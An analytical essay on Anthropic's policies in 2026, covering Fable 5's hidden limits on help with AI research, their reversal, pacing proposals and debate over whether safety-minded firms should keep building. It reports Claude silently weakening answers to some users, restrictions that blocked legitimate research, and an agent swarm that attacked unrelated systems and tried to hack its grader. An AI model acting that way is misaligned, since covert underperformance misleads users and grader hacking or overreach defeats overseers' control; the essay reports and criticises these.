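A company's motives for warning of a danger don't determine whether the danger is real. A lock maker profits from the fear of burglary, but its motives don't affect burglary statistics. Motives matter less as a company publishes more evidence for its warnings. They matter more when people have to take the company's word for something, as they do with Anthropic's secret biological tests and the redacted parts of its risk reports.

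Four questions help to judge a policy without guessing what its authors privately believe:

- Does it bind the company itself, at some cost?
- Does the company disclose it?
- Is there evidence of the harm it is meant to prevent?
- Would a regulator with no stake in the company choose it?

The answers differ a good deal among Anthropic's own policies:

| Policy | Binds Anthropic? | Disclosed? | Evidence of harm? | Would a neutral regulator choose it? |
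|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's biology block at launch | Partly: it gave up some use by biologists, but its own scientists had the unrestricted model | Yes | Good for planning, weak for laboratory work | Probably a narrower version |
| June testing proposal | Yes | Yes | Strongest for cyberattacks | Probably, with tighter control of evaluators |
| October draft bill | Yes, but loosely | Only after a leak | The same | Unlikely |
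| 14-day wait before a new model helps build the next | Yes | Yes | Mostly forecasts | Probably a longer one |

The biology block had a mixed result on the first question. Anthropic's protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up their work when most outside laboratories could not. There are safety reasons to trust employees more than strangers, and the company later opened a program for vetted biologists. But a company that sells AI for drug discovery while designing drug candidates itself could gain an advantage from such a restriction, whatever its purpose. The company could reduce suspicion of self-interest by giving qualified outsiders access at the same time as its own staff.

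Disclosure matters because it lets customers and rivals challenge a policy before they rely on it. Fable 5's limits on help with AI research fell short of this standard at launch, because users did not know when they were getting a weaker answer. Confidential talks with legislators are common, and many companies would disclose less than Anthropic does. But such talks are harder to defend when a company asks the public to trust it as an unusually candid source of warnings.

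Nobody knows exactly what a neutral regulator would do, but we can compare what a company does voluntarily with what it says the law should require. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build the next one, while Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days. The gap is reasonable in one respect, because a company that waited three months alone would fall behind rivals that did not wait. But Anthropic's voluntary wait is still less than a quarter of what Amodei thinks the danger calls for.

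## Limits on using Claude to develop other AI models

Unlike blocking a biologist's questions, which loses Anthropic some business, refusing to help another company build a frontier model protects its business. Anthropic introduced limits on such help with Fable 5 in June 2026, just over a week after filing confidentially for a stock market listing, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Safety and commercial interest both favored the limits, so we can infer little about Anthropic's motives from its decision to impose them. We can learn more from how the limits worked and which parts the company defended.

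### What Fable 5 did at launch

The limits applied to requests for help developing frontier language models. Anthropic gave three examples in the system card: building the systems that prepare a model's first and largest round of training, writing the software that spreads training across many chips, and designing the chips.

Fable 5 kept answering these requests but gave less effective help, and Anthropic wrote that the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". By contrast, Fable 5 openly handed cybersecurity and biology requests to Opus 4.8. According to the original wording, which Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reproduces, Anthropic could make the help less effective by altering the prompt before the model processed it, pushing the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, or retraining a small set of its parameters. Early prototypes caused repeated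 reasoning failures, but Anthropic said it had fixed this before launch.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Mowshowitz, posting as thezvi, quotes its further estimate in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the affected requests would come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The limits could therefore have affected an AI research group far more than the average suggests. If those organizations used Fable 5 only as much as the average customer, Anthropic would have weakened about 30% of their answers (0.03 ÷ 0.1). If they used it ten times as much, the share would have been about 3%.

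The launch announcement did not mention these limits. In it, Anthropic told customers that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed "effectively the same" as the less restricted Mythos 5. But the hidden limits did not involve a fallback, so sessions with deliberately weakened answers would have counted among those Anthropic described as unaffected.

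### From self-improving AI to a limit on customers

Limits on AI research are more closely connected to extinction risk than the biology block is, because self-improving AI could lead to a loss of control. Anthropic had explained this fear five days before the launch, but justifying a limit on customers requires several further premises.

The argument begins with the claim that current models can substantially speed up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives good evidence for this from inside the company. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. In one recurring test, a model tries to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times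 faster.

Individual productivity gains do not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, a figure Anthropic thought somewhat high. But in August the company did not believe that AI had even doubled the overall pace of its AI research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic had also judged at launch that Mythos 5 was well short of its threshold for automated research, so its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the limits on customers.

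The case for the restriction also depends on faster AI research making a disaster more likely. The system card relies for this premise on the February risk report, in which Anthropic admitted that it "isn't obvious" whether faster development raises or lowers the overall risk. Faster development leaves less time to study models before they become dangerous and for governments to regulate them. But it might also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, or bring about very advanced AI while computing power is still relatively scarce, which would limit how suddenly the technology could improve. Anthropic was right to disclose this uncertainty, but the uncertainty makes the case for the restriction much weaker than the case for keeping weapons instructions from strangers.

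Another premise is that Anthropic's customers would use the help less safely than Anthropic does. The company feared speeding up developers who would build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Some developers probably fit that description, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own safety frameworks, and few university groups could afford to train a frontier model. Anthropic's safeguards depended on the subject of a request, regardless of how careful the person asking was.

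The limits must also slow those developers down. In June, Fable 5 was far ahead on some kinds of programming. It scored 29.3% on the Diamond set of FrontierCode, a test based on real software projects, compared with 5.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so rivals could not easily replace it. But they could still use Opus 4.8, which scored 13.4%, so the limits denied them only part of Claude's advantage. The February report also identified ways Anthropic speeds up the industry that no filter can address. For example, when Anthropic shows that frontier AI makes money, it attracts investment to its competitors.

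Even if all these premises are true, Anthropic needs another one to justify using the same model for its own research. It argues that staying at the frontier lets it develop safety practices that others can copy and gives it credibility with policymakers. This may be true, but any company that trusts its own intentions could use a similar argument to exempt itself.

### Why researchers objected

The concealment angered even people who accepted that Anthropic could restrict its product. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned AI". He asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it did for biology. A researcher who sees a fallback notice can take the work elsewhere, but one who unknowingly receives a weakened answer might spend days looking for a mistake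 in correct code, or abandon a good idea because a test of it failed. Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% doesn't count people who got a normal answer but could no longer be sure it hadn't been weakened.

Hiding the limits can make them harder to evade. If a filter visibly blocks a request, a user can reword the request until it gets through, so the company has to block more broadly. Mowshowitz thinks this was why Anthropic hid the limits, but he still considers the choice a serious mistake, because many more people would worry about sabotage than would ever experience it. He is less suspicious of the restriction itself, and accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to help others build frontier models and that its motives could combine safety and competition.

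Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic had exempted itself from the limits. In a thread quoted by Willison (2026), he proposed the opposite rule, that the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have it. He argued that the frontier would then stop advancing and that no company would gain a dangerous amount of power.

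Howard's rule would not stop progress. A competitor could use Fable 5 to advance the frontier, and the most careless developers would get the same help as everyone else. But Howard does not want to slow self-improving AI. He was pointing out that Anthropic's policy did not match its stated fear, and he was largely right, because restricting companies that are behind does little to slow the leader.

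The best reply to Howard is that a bigger lead would let Anthropic slow down safely. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to delaying a highly capable model mainly when the company is clearly ahead or all its competitors have strong safeguards. If limits on customers widened Anthropic's lead, that commitment would be more likely to apply. The benefit to safety would then depend on Anthropic using its lead to slow down.

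Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, was concerned about the effect on other safety warnings. Goldman quotes him as saying that the "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behavior. Whether or not that argument is correct, people who learn that a company has used safety to justify hidden limits on competitors have less reason to believe its next warning, even if it is well founded.

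*Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, objects to the restriction even when users know about it, and compares it to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to write programs that compete with its own. The comparison shows the threat to competition clearly, but it leaves out Anthropic's main defense, which is that AI could escape human control, a risk nobody expects from a word processor.

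Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, warned that the policy would hold back research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. He thought concentrating these abilities in one company would slow progress generally. Anthropic aimed the limits at frontier language models, so most medical AI should have fallen outside them. But medical researchers could not check this while the limits were hidden. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned trusted access for cybersecurity and biology but announced nothing similar for AI researchers.

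### The reversal

Anthropic backed down on June 10, the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune, and apologized. The company revised the system card on June 11. Fable 5 would now handle flagged requests about frontier AI development as openly as biology questions, either by switching to an Opus model or by refusing and giving a reason.

The restriction remained, as did the ban in Anthropic's terms of service on using Claude to build competing models. The spokesperson warned that the visible safeguards could block more harmless requests than before. A commenter on Lambert's follow-up post reported that Fable had flagged a question about an obscure 2012 research paper.

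Under the revised policy for Fable 5, blocked users get better help as Anthropic releases better Opus models. The gap between what Anthropic's staff and its customers can use therefore depends partly on how quickly the company improves Opus, its second-best model.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In the original card, it justified the limits partly by "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". It removed that sentence from the revised version but kept the concern about speeding up other developers. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic calls the limits "competitive use safeguards". The name may refer only to the ban on building competing models, but it also draws attention to the limits' commercial purpose.

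The change only partly satisfied Lambert. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, he wrote that the silent manipulation had damaged his trust more than restricted access would have. He could now test whether Fable 5 was limiting his work. But he still wanted Anthropic to give academics and nonprofit researchers the model without these safeguards, because science depends on independent people checking and developing one another's ideas.

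### Foreign rivals and copied models

After the backlash, Anthropic added a national security argument. A spokesperson said the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that gets the most out of them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). The limits would prevent foreign adversaries from using Claude to erode that lead, for example by improving their own chips. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* had already inferred from the system card that Anthropic was worried about rivals, especially in China.

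This argument requires only that a hostile government would be more dangerous with better AI, so it does not depend on extinction risk or self-improving AI. It is a good reason to refuse to optimize a chip for such a government, but a poor one for refusing an American university. It even counts against restricting OpenAI or Google, since helping them could extend the American lead. Anthropic can reply that people hide who and where they are, so a filter has to cover everyone. If that is the reason, Anthropic should let researchers through once it has verified who they are.

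Anthropic's separate block on distillation is easier to defend. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains a cheaper model to produce similar answers. The new model can acquire many of the original's abilities without its classifiers.

Anthropic said it had found large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities into competing models in authoritarian countries. From launch, Fable 5 openly passed requests to Opus 4.8 when a classifier detected such an attempt. Lambert does not fully believe Anthropic's claims about Chinese companies without more detail. He suspects Anthropic cannot completely prevent copying without making its models less capable, and thinks researchers would be more sympathetic if it explained this problem.

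The distillation block also protects Anthropic's investment, but it leaves competitors free to do their own research. The limits on frontier development go further because they withhold help from people trying to build their own models.

### Whether the limits were self-serving

The four tests for a self-serving policy give different results for the secrecy, which Anthropic abandoned, and the restriction, which it kept:

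| Test | Hidden limits | Visible restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Does it bind Anthropic at some cost? | No | No |
| Does Anthropic disclose it? | Only in general terms | Yes |
| Is there evidence of the harm? | Partial | Partial |
| Would a neutral regulator choose it? | No | Not while Anthropic is exempt |

The first test is the most damaging. Anthropic's researchers could keep using its best model for work that it restricted for customers, and losing 0.03% of traffic would cost it very little. Fortune (2026) reported that, days before the launch, Anthropic had supported a pause in AI development only if several leading developers in different countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. It restricted its customers without waiting for such an agreement. Its 14-day wait before using a new model to build the next one does restrict its own research, but Anthropic announced that wait more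 than five months after the launch.

The phrase "secret sabotage" slightly overstates how secret the hidden limits were. Anthropic described them on page 13 of a public 319-page document, which a company determined to deceive its customers would be unlikely to do. But users could not tell from this general warning which answers to distrust. Now that the fallback is visible, they can, so the restriction passes the test of disclosure.

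Anthropic has shown that its models speed up its own research, but not that its customers' research makes a catastrophe more likely or that the limits slow the least careful developers. This evidence justifies investigating the danger and perhaps a temporary restriction, but not a permanent ban on a whole area of work.

A neutral regulator might accept some secrecy about how a filter detects misuse, just as banks keep parts of their fraud checks secret. But a bank that suspects fraud stops the payment rather than secretly sending a smaller sum. A regulator worried about self-improving AI might still restrict help with frontier development, but it would have little reason to let the leading company exempt itself and choose which competitors to limit. It would probably also want an exception for vetted academics whose work posed little danger.

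## Whether companies that believe their warnings should keep building

Anthropic limited customers' use of its models for AI research because it feared self-improving AI, yet it kept using its own best models for the same kind of work. Critics who take extinction seriously argue that if AI could kill everyone, blocking some questions does far too little, and the company needs to justify building and selling the models at all.

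Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. If he is right, the expected number of deaths is at least 800 million (0.1 × 8 billion). A filter on virology questions would barely reduce that number, because it guards against misuse rather than loss of control.

### Resignations, a public statement and a lawsuit

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after about three years in AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic. In *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, Constantin (2026) quotes him accusing AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He also wrote that AI developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade ends. He left two months before he would have received his shares, and said he had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value.

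Coxon had spent only about four months at Anthropic, but colleagues who knew the company better backed him up. Hubinger confirmed that staff do hold this belief. Samuel Marks, another researcher there, said that more senior staff tended to be more concerned. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. This claim is more useful to outsiders than his 10% estimate of extinction risk, which nobody can check, because Anthropic could respond by publishing a plan.

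Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. A very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because the public had turned against data centers earlier in 2026. He also points out that attention can attract more attention whether a claim is true or false, so Coxon's larger audience does not make his warning more credible than Leike's. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", while a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning.

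In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to quit. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had earlier left a grantmaking organization to help design Claude's character, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. People like him may make the models safer, but their presence also lends the company credibility, whether or not the company deserves it.

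As Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, critics signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and quietly weakening its safety pledges. The signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, several Fields Medal-winning mathematicians, and the heads of groups that campaign for a pause. The statement's contact addresses belong to the Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 statement on extinction Amodei had signed.

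Guillaume Verdon, best known for arguing that AI should advance faster, also signed. He and the pause campaigners are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead, and the statement proposes nothing specific. According to the statement, Anthropic's rivals are racing too, so a customer who switched to one of them would not obviously make anyone safer. The signatures are good evidence that distrust of Anthropic extends well beyond people who fear extinction, but weaker evidence for any particular remedy.

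On November 12, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The warnings are relevant to whether the leaders acted responsibly because they show what the leaders believed, but they do not prove that the danger is real. If the suit succeeded mainly because of the warnings, other executives would learn not to give them.

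Twelve days later, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at the two companies no longer thought their strongest internal models could be safely released. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some insiders believed they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models internal. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Anthropic is right about internal use, because a loss of control could begin before a model goes on sale.

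### Whether others would build it anyway

The companies give five reasons to keep building. They say that rivals would build the technology anyway, that a careful builder lowers the total risk, that working at the frontier gives them influence, that sales pay for safety research, and that stopping alone would change little. A company could be right about some of these and wrong about others.

If one company stopped building today, its rivals would clearly continue. Several American companies can build frontier models, and Chinese ones are not far behind. In one of its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic imagines Chinese companies overtaking American ones, and authoritarian governments using the best models for automated repression, after American policymakers fail to close the gaps in their controls on computing power. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies are starting from "a position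 of great strength". If tighter controls could keep them ahead, competition with China is a weaker reason to hurry.

The claim was less convincing when Amodei first acted on it. He helped lead OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, he argued that the company should scale up its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately. Other companies became more interested after GPT-3, but Google did not fully commit to large language models until ChatGPT succeeded in late 2022. People who feared a race therefore helped to start one. Someone else might have started it a few years later, but those extra years would have helped anyone trying to make AI safe.

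### Whether a careful builder lowers the total risk

Being more careful than one's rivals does not by itself reduce the danger. Imagine two companies racing to build a superintelligent system, with a 10% chance that the winner's system kills everyone. A third company joins, and its system would carry only a 5% risk. If each company is equally likely to win, the overall risk is the average of the three, and it depends on how the newcomer affects the other two:

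| Effect of the careful company on its rivals | Risk from each rival's system | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| It never joins | 10% | 10% |
| It joins and they do not change | 10% | 8.3% |
| It joins and they copy its precautions | 8% | 7% |
| It joins and they hurry | 13% | 10.3% |

The careful company does more harm than good if its entry pushes each rival's risk above 12.5%. The example also assumes that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If all the companies finish their systems and any one system could kill everyone, a third company raises the total risk, from 19% to about 23% if the risks are independent.

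Amodei argues that rivals will copy his company's precautions because they compete with it for staff, and sometimes for customers and good publicity. He calls this a "race to the top" and insists that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

His view has some support outside the company. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, strongly criticizes Anthropic but accepts that it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. CA23 also considers Anthropic's models better aligned than OpenAI's in ordinary use.

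The best-informed case that Anthropic also sped up its rivals is *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) by Shaya Zarkesh, who joined the company in October 2024 and led an internal research infrastructure team before leaving around August 2026. Zarkesh believes Anthropic significantly accelerated the race in three ways: it pushed the frontier forward itself, Chinese companies copied its models through distillation, and its success pressured OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improving AI.

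He also says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do any research that made models more capable, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress toward self-improving AI as desirable.

Zarkesh does not estimate how much faster the race became, and OpenAI and Google would have competed fiercely even without Anthropic. But the change he describes matters because a company that stays just behind the leader can spread good practices while adding less pressure to the race. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the same point and adds that Anthropic is encouraging rivals to join two races at once, one toward safer practices and the other toward superintelligence. He thinks the first does not justify the second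 if even the best current practices are inadequate.

### Influence and money

Amodei would have found it harder to start a public debate about slowing down if he ran a small laboratory. His September essay drew favorable replies from the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX within days, and Anthropic has helped shape several state laws. CA23 also describes commercial success as extremely useful for influencing policy.

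That influence justifies continuing to build only if the company uses it to reduce the danger. Anthropic's leaked draft bill from October left out Amodei's ideas on pacing. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into law. That reasonably explains a few weeks' delay, but Congress still saw a weaker proposal than the one Amodei was making in public.

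Leaving can also bring influence. Coxon was junior compared with Amodei, yet his resignation got senators talking about extinction. His case suggests that influence is more a reason to have worked at a frontier AI company than a reason to stay. It doesn't show that people who never join one can have the same effect, since he had an audience partly because he had worked there.

Zarkesh worries that the defense of building also distorts how Anthropic uses its influence. The company justifies its speed partly by its distrust of competitors, so evidence that OpenAI shares its concerns is welcome but also weakens that justification. He believes Anthropic's hawkish attitude toward its rivals and China has made cooperation harder. He says he did not see the full extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left. This is one person's account of the thinking inside a company, and rivals may have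 earned some of the distrust, but Anthropic does have a conflict of interest when it judges them.

Sales pay for safety research, and Anthropic has published a good deal of it. Zarkesh credits the company with recently moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. But sales also pay for larger models, and a company that spent one dollar on safety for every five on capability could add to the problem faster than it found solutions. Amodei says Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks, but without an exact figure outsiders can't judge the balance.

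Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh a social mission against profit, but going public brings in new shareholders who will expect growth. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) cites the planned share offering as evidence, saying that Amodei was not worried enough to delay it. The offering went ahead, and the shares were trading by the end of November. A public company has to disclose more, and the money could pay for safety work, so the sale does not prove Karpf right. But it made slowing down more expensive while Amodei was calling for a slowdown.

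### Whether stopping alone would change anything

The most discussed defense of continuing to build is *Against SURA*, an essay by Scott Alexander, who had earlier argued that AI safety is not a corporate plot. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", his name for the view that safety-minded companies should stop building and their employees should quit, even if nobody follows.

Alexander would prefer governments and companies to agree on a pause. His second choice, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If both fail, he wants those companies to be as far ahead as possible so they can use their lead to make the technology safe. He thinks many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on this last plan, and that those companies would give it up if they stopped alone.

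Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that this is Alexander's strongest point. But he believes people need an extremely good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone, and that reasonable forms of stopping and speaking out would probably help even if the race continued.

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin finds the fallback plan hard to distinguish from ordinary racing. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he compares it with the openly nationalistic argument that America should dominate AI. Both, he writes, rest on the claim that "we are the good guys" and should therefore build dangerous AI first. The motives differ, and a careful company might stop to work on safety once it was ahead. Until then, its rivals see only a competitor going as fast as it can, which gives them strong reason to speed up.

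The fallback also depends on a useful lead. CA23 predicts that Anthropic's lead will be less than a month when it reaches the most capable AI it can control. If so, Anthropic would race for years to gain a few weeks for safety work at the end.

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Resolution, thinks the argument is about the wrong kind of pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one leading company stop its capability research on its own terms and move the staff to alignment and products. Other companies and governments could then help strengthen the pause. If they did not join, the company would resume training.

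A short trial pause would greatly weaken the claim that stopping alone changes nothing, because the company would be stopping to find out whether others would follow. It would lose some time and perhaps its lead, but it would keep its staff, revenue and ability to return. A rival could exploit the pause by waiting for it to end, and Irving acknowledges that the evidence of whether it had worked would be ambiguous and that companies rarely act on such evidence. These problems are reasons to set a date and conditions in advance, but a short trial could still be useful. Anthropic's decision to delay part of its next model's training by at least six weeks is a small version of the idea, though it does not include the halt to capability research that Irving proposes.

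### Why Amodei changed his mind about slowing down

Amodei still opposes a full stop, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, he had argued for slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without ending training or technical progress.

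In 2023, Amodei saw little sense in the six-month pause that others proposed, because he did not know what developers would do with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in significant ways. He compares studying their alignment to trying to learn human psychology from "experiments on bacteria". But he regards today's models as a rich source of evidence about what can go wrong, and believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

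Two developments persuaded him. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, sacrificed individual agents for the group and tried to hack the program grading them.

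The incident did little damage, but Amodei worries about what a more capable swarm with similar aims could do. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months one might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, and he estimates the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. That is far above the $1 billion threshold for catastrophe in California law but well short of extinction, so his most concrete argument for slowing the whole field does not depend on anyone dying.

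His case for slowing now is stronger than his case against slowing in 2023. He was probably right that alignment researchers could have learned less from the models of that time. But he also writes that pacing would give society more time for public debate, which was just as true in 2023. Legislators could have used the time to pass laws on testing, and companies could have built up independent evaluators before they needed them. A company that rejects delay until the danger is visible may leave too little time for the institutions that a delay is supposed to help.

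### What the pacing plan requires of Anthropic

The September plan has three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has since done. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law might prevent them from coordinating. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China, while keeping controls on chip exports. Amodei says the steps don't have to happen strictly in that order.

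In November he outlined a law based on five principles. It would make companies assess their models' risks, accept tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI could improve itself, so that the process never became fully recursive, and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. In most areas, the federal rules would set a minimum that states could exceed. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with the provisions on state law and liability, which are also a clear improvement on the October draft, which would have overridden parts of state law.

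Most of the plan does not yet bind Anthropic:

| Proposal | Anthropic's position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments | California law requires a published framework; its own policy adds regular risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Voluntary for now, with annual audits under Illinois law from 2028 |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary and already under way |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Voluntary 14-day wait, against the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law |
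| Pacing the frontier | Voluntary delay of at least six weeks to part of the next model's training |
| Agreements with rivals and other countries | No binding limit on its pace |

Amodei describes the voluntary measures as first steps that Anthropic hopes to formalize over time. Until then, Anthropic can reverse them, as it has reversed earlier promises. They are still more relevant to extinction risk than the biology block, because they affect how Anthropic builds its models. Zarkesh, who doubts that the world is better off with Anthropic in it, calls the recent measures meaningful sacrifices.

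### OpenAI, Musk and the problem of agreeing on a speed

OpenAI took a similar position a few days before Amodei's September essay. Lehane (2026), its head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, and would not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it could do so safely. He also called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to support. According to Karpf, Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded favorably to Amodei's plan.

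Replying favorably is easy, and Musk did not observe the moratorium he called for in 2023. OpenAI has since taken a more substantial step by publishing its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and roughly indicate its strength before further training. Zarkesh calls this a "true olive branch" because laboratories guard such figures closely and OpenAI had no assurance that its rivals would publish theirs.

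The figures could help companies agree on a speed, for example by limiting how much the loss may fall each year. But Zarkesh warns that they are only a rough guide to how much harm a model could cause, which also depends on its later training, alignment and safeguards. A limit based on them might also favor OpenAI. Any measure will suit some companies better than others, and each company can find respectable reasons to reject measures that hurt it.

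These statements undermine the argument that companies must race because others will build it anyway. If the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX all say they would accept a coordinated slowdown, then the race is at least partly a problem they could help solve. Some may be bluffing, and Chinese companies have not joined them. A public offer with dates and terms would show which of them meant it.

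### Two objections to Amodei's position

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that Anthropic neither speaks nor acts as its leaders' beliefs require. He is unsure whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because one can do it more safely than the competition, but he is sure that anyone who takes on that responsibility also takes on a greater one to do everything possible to change the circumstances that supposedly make it necessary.

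Soares cites a September television interview as an example of evasive speech. Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei instead discussed whether Coxon had mainly been criticizing Anthropic, and the closest he came to an answer was saying that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Amodei has elsewhere put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, which few people would call low. He could reconcile the two statements by saying, as he argued in November, that good choices would make the risk much smaller, but a plain answer to Cooper would have been "yes, though I think we can prevent it".

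Soares's point about action is harder to answer with a better interview. Amodei has done more than most executives to change the circumstances, by writing two essays, lobbying for state laws and accepting some delay. But he has not done everything possible, because he has not asked governments to stop the race if pacing fails, and his company circulated a federal bill that omitted pacing.

Karpf is willing to believe that Amodei means what he says, but objects to an AI company helping to write the rules for its own industry. He expects that embedded evaluators without the legal authority of bank supervisors would end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

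He also doubts that evaluators could stay independent while earning much less than the people they check. He cites advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic paying around $400,000 and imagines an evaluator with the same skills earning a fifth of an employee's pay, which would be $80,000. The evaluator would have an obvious reason to stay on good terms with a possible future employer.

Karpf overstates his case when he says Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. The September plan calls for governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, and the November plan would write them into law. He is right about the current situation, though, because the companies still set their own pace. His argument applies however sincere their leaders are. He wants a system in which Amodei's beliefs would matter less, whereas Soares wants Amodei to act on them.

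### Risk to people who never agreed to it

All five parts of the companies' defense concern the size of the risk, and none gives a reason why a company may impose it on people who had no say. Most of those people do not work for Anthropic, own its shares or use its products.

Suppose two companies are digging in a mountain above a town for a mineral that can cure a common disease. Whichever reaches it first has a 10% chance of bringing the mountain down on the town. A third company has better engineers and would run only a 5% risk. If it joins and all three are equally likely to get there first, the danger to the town falls from 10% to 8.3%. Is it acceptable for the third company to start digging without asking anyone?

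If the townspeople could not stop the other two companies, they would probably want the third to dig as well. Doctors treat unconscious patients on similar grounds, because the patient cannot answer and would probably agree. But the townspeople can answer, so the third company could tell them the odds and ask whether they wanted three digs, one or none. When it can ask them, a guess about what they would say is not a good substitute for their answer.

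Some residents would want the digging to continue. People with the disease may die without the mineral, and Amodei's father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Unanimous consent is impossible, and requiring it would let any one resident block the cure. Societies usually let elected governments set limits instead. Few people have personally agreed to let aircraft fly over their homes, but legislators regulate the airlines, and the danger to people below is tiny. Nobody would license an airline whose planes had a one in twenty chance of destroying the city beneath them, even if its competitors' planes were twice as dangerous.

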